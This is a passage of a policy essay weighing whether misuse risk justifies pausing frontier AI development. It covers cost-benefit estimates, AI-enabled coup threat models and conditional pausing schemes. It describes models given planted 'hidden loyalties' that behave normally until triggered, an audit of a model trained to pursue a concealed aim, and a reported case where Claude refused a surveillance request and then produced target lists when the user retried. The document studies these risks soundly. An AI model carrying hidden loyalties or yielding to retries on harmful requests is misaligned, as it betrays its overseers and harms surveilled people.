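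In a later paper, Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI development goes ahead. He explicitly includes the risk from "bad actors", such as people using AI to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's income. In his baseline case, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of national output a year. The best level is at least 1 per cent in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

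The misuse risk in the worked example is much smaller than 1 per cent, but it would still justify a lot of spending on defence. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing the larger risk would be worth about $146 a year to each American, or $50 billion to the country. The White House's 2021 pandemic plan would have cost at most $9.3 billion a year, so it would pay for itself if it removed about a fifth of that risk, even without counting any protection against natural pandemics.

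### When nobody knows how fast safety will improve

A regulator has to choose the length of a pause before knowing how much safer it will make the world. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for misalignment. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year.

In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers have to halve the risk nearly six times. This takes at least 17 months, even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. At the lowest productivity for which Gan shows a workable plan, doing the safety research first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8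 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

The general lesson applies to misuse too, because a regulator cannot promise that a one-year pause will be enough without knowing how quickly defences will improve. The numbers do not apply, however, because the 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment about losing control of AI, and computing power does much less to speed up a mask factory or a vaccine trial.

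Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger that builds up each month while a model is in use. If models are obedient, the first mostly disappears, apart from the risk of theft. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), counts misuse as part of the second. Gan assumes this second danger ends once development is complete, so slowing down gives it more time to build up. But misuse does not end then, because attackers could keep using the finished model, so delaying that model may reduce their opportunities.

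### Extinction, future generations and tiny probabilities

Most misuse disasters would have little effect on how many people ever live, but extinction would prevent every future generation. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that the possible number of future people is so large that almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs a delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in a billion.

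Misuse could easily meet that standard. In the example, AI adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic even with targeted measures in place. If one in a million of those epidemics would end humanity, preventing them for a year would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. A chance that small makes almost no difference to people who count only those alive today. Even if one epidemic in a thousand caused extinction, the average death toll of an epidemic would rise by only about 8 million, to roughly 18 million.

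Many people reasonably distrust conclusions that depend on such tiny probabilities. No survey or experiment can distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. Bostrom argues in the same paper that even a 1 per cent chance of an astronomically large benefit could be worth an astronomical amount. But a 1 per cent chance is often much easier to assess than a chance of one in a billion.

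The same arithmetic can count against a pause. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom warns that pausing could shift AI development into military programmes, cause conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating, or lead to a dangerous burst of progress when the pause ends. If any of these raised the chance of extinction by more than one in a billion, it could cancel the benefit. Concern for future generations therefore supports a pause only if it prevents more extinction risk than it creates, and nobody has good estimates of either.

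Someone who gives future people that much weight also has to compare a pause with other ways to reduce the risk of extinction, such as respirators and clean air, which are much less likely to start a conflict between governments.

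## What if the misusers are governments or the AI companies themselves?

The estimates of lives saved by a pause include only deaths from epidemics. They leave out the possibility that a president, a general or the head of an AI company uses obedient models to take or keep power, which might kill fewer people but still do lasting damage. Safeguards and vetted access mostly restrict outsiders, but these people may decide what the models refuse and who gets to use them.

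### How obedient models remove a check on power

Seizing a country requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning somebody, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone cooperates is about 0.004 per cent (0.99^1000). If AI did the work of all but 20 people, the chance would be about 82 per cent (0.99^20). These figures exaggerate the effect, because real coups can survive some refusals and a soldier is more likely to obey if he expects the others to, but a plot that needs fewer people is still easier to carry out.

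*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could reduce the number of people needed for a coup. One way is for a leader to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. For example, a head of state could order military robots and government software that take instructions only from his office, and justify them as more efficient. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, worries about the same thing in tax enforcement. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he worries that AI agents sent after a government's opponents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign.

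Davidson and colleagues also consider hidden loyalties. An executive or a foreign spy could train a model to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular person. If the company then used that model to build its successors, they could inherit the loyalty, and an army might eventually install one of them. This is misuse rather than misalignment, because a person planted the loyalty on purpose.

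Their remaining worry is that the leaders of an AI company could keep its best model for themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy. A human workforce of that size would be hard to keep secret, but almost nobody outside the company would need to know about the model.

No one has attempted a coup like this, and today's models cannot replace an army. The paper is mostly a forecast of what more capable systems would make possible.

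### Surveillance and propaganda with today's models

AI has already replaced some of the staff that repression used to need. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to do most of the engineering on a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from that feature. A team of human engineers might have included someone who objected or talked to a journalist. Banning the consultant's account may not have stopped the platform, because it ran on local models.

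According to Anthropic, a single office in China now does intelligence work on religious groups that once took many teams of analysts, and it produces thousands of investigations a month. Two Iranian units used Claude to build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times app and harvested people's identities from social networks. One of the units also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts.

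Claude refused some of these requests, but not reliably. It declined to write a weekly report for a Chinese user on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". With the Iranian units, it refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often helped write the software. Such software is difficult for a safeguard to distinguish because much of the code in a surveillance system resembles the code in any other database.

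The influence campaigns look less effective. Anthropic links one, with high confidence, to United Arab Emirates officials. It used about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, under the borrowed name of a Sudanese human rights organisation. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered the testimony. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters ran about a thousand fake accounts, but there is no evidence that it reached real communities. These cases show that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, but not that it changes many minds.

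As with the cyberattacks in the same threat report, outsiders can check little of this, and a pause would not have prevented it because the models were already being sold. The governments still needed people to make arrests.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer can also refuse a government openly, as Anthropic did in early 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed. On 3 March the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its contracts as a supply-chain risk, a label it normally gives to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

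The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and it has won one and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found the designation under one law illegal and concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the first law requires a bad motive. The majority in Washington held that the second does not, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

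The court's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and cost lives. The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges, who said the test depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling covers work for the Pentagon, including work by its contractors, but not work for the rest of the federal government.

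On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not appear to have decided yet. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He complained that its limits go beyond the two it emphasises, and include limits on weapons development and managing battles.

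Both sides have a point about unchecked power. An elected government can reasonably object to a private company deciding which lawful operations it may carry out. But if the government can blacklist any supplier that refuses, other suppliers will be less willing to refuse. Obedient models would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whose orders a model should obey.

Anthropic's refusal also protects people only while the government has no good substitute. The Pentagon can buy from a competitor, or run an open-weight model without asking anyone.

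### Why the earlier remedies work differently

Refusal training and classifiers don't stop a developer's leaders, who can order a version of the model without them. A government can demand one too. Barak expects heavy pressure to reduce refusals in models used for classified work, because soldiers need systems that behave predictably.

Limiting access to vetted users works fairly well against criminals, but it can make misuse by governments and AI companies worse. If only a few dozen approved organisations have the best hacking model, they can spy on everyone else as well as defend themselves better. A government that controls the list can leave out its critics. Unlike the danger in biology, which grows as more people gain a capability, the danger of a seizure of power is greatest when very few people have it.

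For this reason, Barak wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. He wants models to refuse to help with biological weapons, to buy time for better defences, but he wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models as well. He works for a company that profits from wide access, though his argument does not depend on that. A stronger objection is that the risk of an AI-enabled coup is also hypothetical and hard to measure, so his rule might permit restrictions only after somebody had nearly succeeded.

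### Would a pause give the law time to catch up?

The Pentagon case is good evidence that courts move more slowly than AI companies. The appeals court took almost seven months to rule on the March designation, and the case is not over. In the meantime, Anthropic released Mythos Preview and then Fable 5. The judges were also interpreting procurement law, so even a final ruling will not settle how AI may be used in domestic surveillance. Barak warns that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. A pause would let legislatures and courts catch up.

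There are two further reasons to stop early. First, the models that could replace soldiers and most officials do not exist yet, so a pause now would hold back most of the added danger of a coup. It would hold back less of the danger from hacking, which today's models already help with. Second, a successful coup would be hard to reverse, because the people who had misused AI would be in charge.

The extra time from a pause helps only if someone uses it to write rules. Barak points out that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and he would not assume that a pause provides useful time. This doubt is more serious for misuse by governments than for biological misuse. Nearly every government wants its people to survive a pandemic, but an executive that benefits from weak limits on surveillance has little reason to spend a pause strengthening them.

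A pause could also lock in a company's lead, since whoever was ahead when everybody stopped would still be ahead at the end. That company's leaders would also have more time to use their best unreleased model, unless the pause covered use as well as training. Barak compares locking in a lead this way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the position of countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Letting other companies catch up would remove the advantage, but it would also mean that an open-weight model could help with a biological attack sooner.

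Enforcing the pause would also require giving inspectors access to data centres, and the government behind them could exempt its own military. In one of Barak's scenarios, a terrorist attack leads the United States to withdraw all new models from general use. The best models are then used only for AI research and national security, China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The scenario is not a forecast, but the June export order had already shown how quickly a government can take a model away from the public.

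But a pause does not have to centralise power. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* includes complete transparency about research and wide distribution of AI. He thinks a pause that governments can verify should remain an option. The AI Futures Project's proposed stopgap would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would also leave little of it for secret projects.

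### Narrower ways to prevent a seizure of power

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each measure would do against the dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Measure | Systems openly loyal to a leader | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits on official use | Helps if courts can enforce them | Little help | Little help |
| Audits of models | Little help, because the loyalty is no secret | Helps if auditors have full access | Little help |
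| Shared access | Gives courts and opponents similar tools | Helps if the models come from different developers | Helps most |
| Limits on secret internal use | Little help | Makes a loyalty harder to plant | Helps |
| Worldwide pause on training | Delays systems that could replace soldiers | Delays new models, but people could still alter old ones | Preserves the leader's advantage |

A law could require government software to refuse to compile a dossier without a court order, and to record every request. On the Malian platform, one consultant could switch the check off, so someone outside the agency would have to control it. Barak suggests using AI to monitor officials, because an AI monitor can read far more documents than a person and is safer to show secret material, since its operators can erase its memory afterwards. He does not want models to leak secrets on their own initiative,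 partly because a model in a classified system sees too little of the outside world to recognise a coup.

Audits for hidden loyalties have some experimental support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth failed, and it could only prompt the model and read its answers. Auditors therefore probably need the weights or training data, which companies guard closely. The concealed aim in the experiment was not loyalty to a person. Auditors would also have to check which model was running, because a company's owner could show them a model without hidden loyalties and use another.

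Shared access conflicts with preventing biological attacks only if everyone gets every capability. Fable 5 shows that a developer can give the public a strong general model and still block most virology. An opposition party or a newspaper needs help analysing budgets and finding security flaws in its own systems far more than it needs help with virology. Hacking is harder to block selectively because attack and defence use the same skills.

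Limits on secret internal use seem the most neglected of these measures. Rules could require a company to tell outside overseers what its unreleased models can do, keep records of large internal projects for them to inspect, and have several people approve the most sensitive projects. Companies would resist in order to protect trade secrets, and classified projects would be even harder to oversee. But these limits would apply to the people whom ordinary safeguards miss.

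The threat of a power grab supports the third premise of the argument for a pause better than biological or cyber misuse does. That premise is that targeted measures will not contain the danger, and in this case the people who would have to adopt the measures are among those they are meant to restrain. But these people would also design and enforce the pause, which weakens the fourth premise, that a pause would lower total risk. A halt to training alone could leave a few companies and governments with the best models and no competitors catching up. Overall, this kind of misuse does not make a better case for a general pause, though that could change if the pause also covered secret use of unreleased models and no single government could exempt itself.

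## Would a pause that depends on failed safeguards be easier to justify?

Governments could let companies keep training frontier models, and stop a company only when one of its models reaches a dangerous capability that the company's safeguards and security cannot contain. This conditional pause would be easier to justify than halting all frontier development now, because it would take effect only after targeted measures had failed, whereas supporters of a general pause have to show in advance that those measures will fail.

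Pausing only if safeguards fail could turn an expected loss of life into an expected gain. In the middle row of the earlier estimate, a one-year pause saves 60,000 lives on balance if targeted measures fail, and loses 50,000 if they work. Suppose the chance of failure is 20 per cent. Pausing regardless would lose 28,000 lives on average (0.2 × 60,000 − 0.8 × 50,000). Pausing only after a failure would save 12,000 if the test for failure were perfect. If the test caught 80 per cent of failures and raised a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other cases, the pause would still save about 5,600. The advantage shrinks if attackers strike before anyone notices that the safeguards have failed.

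### Why the rule can reach training

Delaying a model's release limits attackers' access but doesn't rule out misuse, because thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model and employees can misuse it. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for regulation, Anthropic (2026) asks for security that withstands insiders as well as outsiders.

Misuse gives a company little reason to stop training its next model unless the company cannot protect that model from thieves. In that case, not training the model is the only sure way to prevent its theft.

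Anthropic's own training delay seems to have begun as a security measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company's October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The November announcement added alignment as a reason. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The delay may be the closest any company has come to pausing development over misuse. But as Tech Trenches points out, outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished.

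### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a conditional pause for the whole industry. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models. The developer also restricts similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
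3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

In this scheme, a model "fails" if it has a dangerous capability, and whether its safeguards work matters only when the developer wants to resume. That trigger is too broad for misuse because it could stop work on a model that its developer had already secured and restricted to vetted users. A better trigger would require both a dangerous capability and evidence that the safeguards do not work.

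It is also unclear which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models' design, size, training data or computing power, but leave the definition open. If hacking skill comes from general programming skill, almost all frontier models would count as similar, and the third step could become a general pause.

They describe four ways to run the scheme: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. They think the shared auditor best balances usefulness against what companies might accept, and they want a legal requirement eventually. They regard voluntary pauses as a stopgap, because a single developer that refuses to take part could cause severe harm.

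### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has an unusually firm rule that if a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In biology, a model reaches that level if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model that helps novices make known weapons is only at the High level, which requires security controls during development and safeguards before release, but no halt.

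OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt. An earlier version of that standard depended more on results, allowing further development only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower.

The August hold on Astra was the rule's first real test, and OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework at the time, though it had expected to update it before any model became that capable. The rewritten version does not appear to be public yet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

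Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped it. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties protective measures to levels of dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett found no explicit commitment to pause and no defined thresholds in the company's earlier statement on testing. The framework adds thresholds, but it does not guarantee that the company will pause when a model crosses one.

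Vague promises are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing. The scores assess written policies rather than companies' conduct, and they predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

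### Giving a public body the power to block a model

In June 2026 Anthropic set out options for letting a government agency block unsafe models. The agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

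Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, which might have to go to court to get any of these remedies and might not be allowed to act on its own opinion of the risk. These limits would have made the June export order harder to impose, since an outside evaluator would first have had to find a serious danger.

But none of the listed remedies would stop a company from training a model. The rules would also cover only developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and pass a threshold for revenue or research spending, so they could miss a small company with a dangerous model specialised in biology.

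Amodei went further in November. According to UA.News, he wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, and the Associated Press quotes him as supporting blocks on training as well as release. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his principles for legislation as a minimum.

OpenAI responded the same day with a similar idea. It wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But it would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not measure whether it can help design a virus. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can monitor a model's behaviour, which matters more for misalignment than for misuse. InfoCom's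 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced, and that outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

### Who decides that the safeguards have failed?

At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders deciding whether to stop would therefore also answer for the lost revenue. This arrangement is common, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies no marks for internal audit.

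The AI Futures Project would instead give several outside assessors the same access as employees and combine their estimates of the risk. It expects companies to pressure the assessors, and it warns that a hostile government could abuse the system because judgments of risk are subjective. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that worry realistic. A cap on computing power would be harder to use against one company, but it would not test safeguards.

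False alarms are a bigger problem if one failed test stops the whole industry. Suppose five companies each test four models a year, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one needless industry-wide pause is then 64 per cent a year (1 − 0.95^20). Requiring a second independent test to confirm the first would cut that chance to about 5 per cent. Some false alarms might also be deliberate. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer could trigger a pause to hold back its rivals if it is leading, or to catch up if it is behind.

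The best evidence also comes late, because a laboratory trial like Active Site's takes months, while companies often plan a release within weeks. A workable rule would therefore start with quick tests and use slower trials to confirm or overturn their results. OpenAI already combines automated tests with deeper studies. It treats its results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

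A provisional hold can be justified without proof that a model is unsafe. If delaying a safe model for a month does a tenth as much harm as releasing an unsafe one for a month, a hold is worthwhile once the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds about 9 per cent (1 in 11). The hold would give the developer a strong incentive to pay for a quick, credible trial.

### When a competitor keeps going

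OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more cautious than the rival.

This exception makes some sense for misuse, because refusing a request prevents little harm once attackers can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk relative to one another could all lower their standards. Limiting the exception to the capability that has already spread would be safer than relaxing every safeguard in biology.

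Companies could avoid this problem by agreeing to stop together, but competition law may not allow it. Alaga and Schuett, who are not antitrust specialists, point to Article 101 of the EU treaty and Section 1 of the American Sherman Act, which restrict agreements between competitors. They warn that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could reduce the legal risk by promising separately to stop, or by having a shared auditor notify each of them.

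In September Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in AI companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His examples included independent auditors and written safety cases before major training runs, which a company can adopt on its own. But an agreement between rivals to stop training is legally riskier, so a law that requires each company to stop would be a sounder basis for a pause.

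### Stopping the activity that causes the danger

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that a restriction should act on the layer of AI development where the risk arises, whether that is data centres, research, training or deployment. The post proposes taxing the deployment of powerful models if they cause mass unemployment, because that harm grows with use. For catastrophic misuse, it proposes limiting the computing power companies spend on research and training, because that danger comes mainly from models becoming more capable.

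Making a pause depend on failed safeguards is a good principle, but for obedient models it usually supports restricting release and tightening security instead of pausing research. A dangerous model that nobody can steal and only trusted people can use adds little misuse risk, however capable it is. Pausing training is the right response when the company cannot protect the weights or intends to publish them.

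felipecalerof generally prefers adjustable limits to a complete pause. A short pause that comes too early can end before the dangerous period begins, and progress may then speed up as companies use the better chips and methods that accumulated in the meantime. Lingering just below a dangerous capability also gives thieves and rivals more time. A complete pause may still be right if the danger would appear suddenly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparations take too long. The last condition is a real possibility in biology, where defences can take years.

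### A biological model fails its test

Suppose a company has finished a model that crosses a biological risk threshold, and outside testers get past its safeguards. An open-weight equivalent is expected in four months. The main defence, perhaps mandatory screening of DNA orders, will be ready in 12 months at the normal pace, or six with a crash programme.

| Response | Attackers gain the capability | Defence is ready | Months of exposure |
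|---|---|---|---|
| Release the model anyway | Now | Month 12 | 12 |
| Release hold | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 |
| Release hold and training halt at this company | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 |
| Release hold and crash programme | Month 4 | Month 6 | 2 |
| The same, and the open-weight developer waits two months | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |

The release hold is clearly worthwhile because it keeps the capability from most attackers for four months, and the company can end it early if repaired safeguards pass a new outside test. After month 4, the hold achieves much less because attackers can download the other model.

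Halting training at this company does not shorten the exposure, because the dangerous model already exists and the open-weight developer is still working. A halt would make sense if the testers had also found that the company could not protect its weights, since theft of the next model might do more harm. The company would still have to secure the model it already has. If thieves had a 2 per cent chance of stealing that model each month, the chance of theft over four months would be about 8 per cent, whether or not training continued.

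The crash programme saves the most lives. If each month of exposure causes 10,000 expected deaths, as in the earlier example when targeted measures fail, the release hold saves 40,000 lives and the crash programme saves another 60,000. These figures assume that the defence stops the attacks completely, which screening alone would not do. A pause that banned all use might also slow the defence, because the company could otherwise let vetted scientists use the model to work on vaccines and detection.

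Persuading the open-weight developer to wait two months would save a further 20,000 lives. Coordinated pausing would help most here, and the developer could keep training and would only have to delay publishing the weights. But if that developer were in China, an American regulator could not order it to wait, and the two governments would need an agreement already in place.
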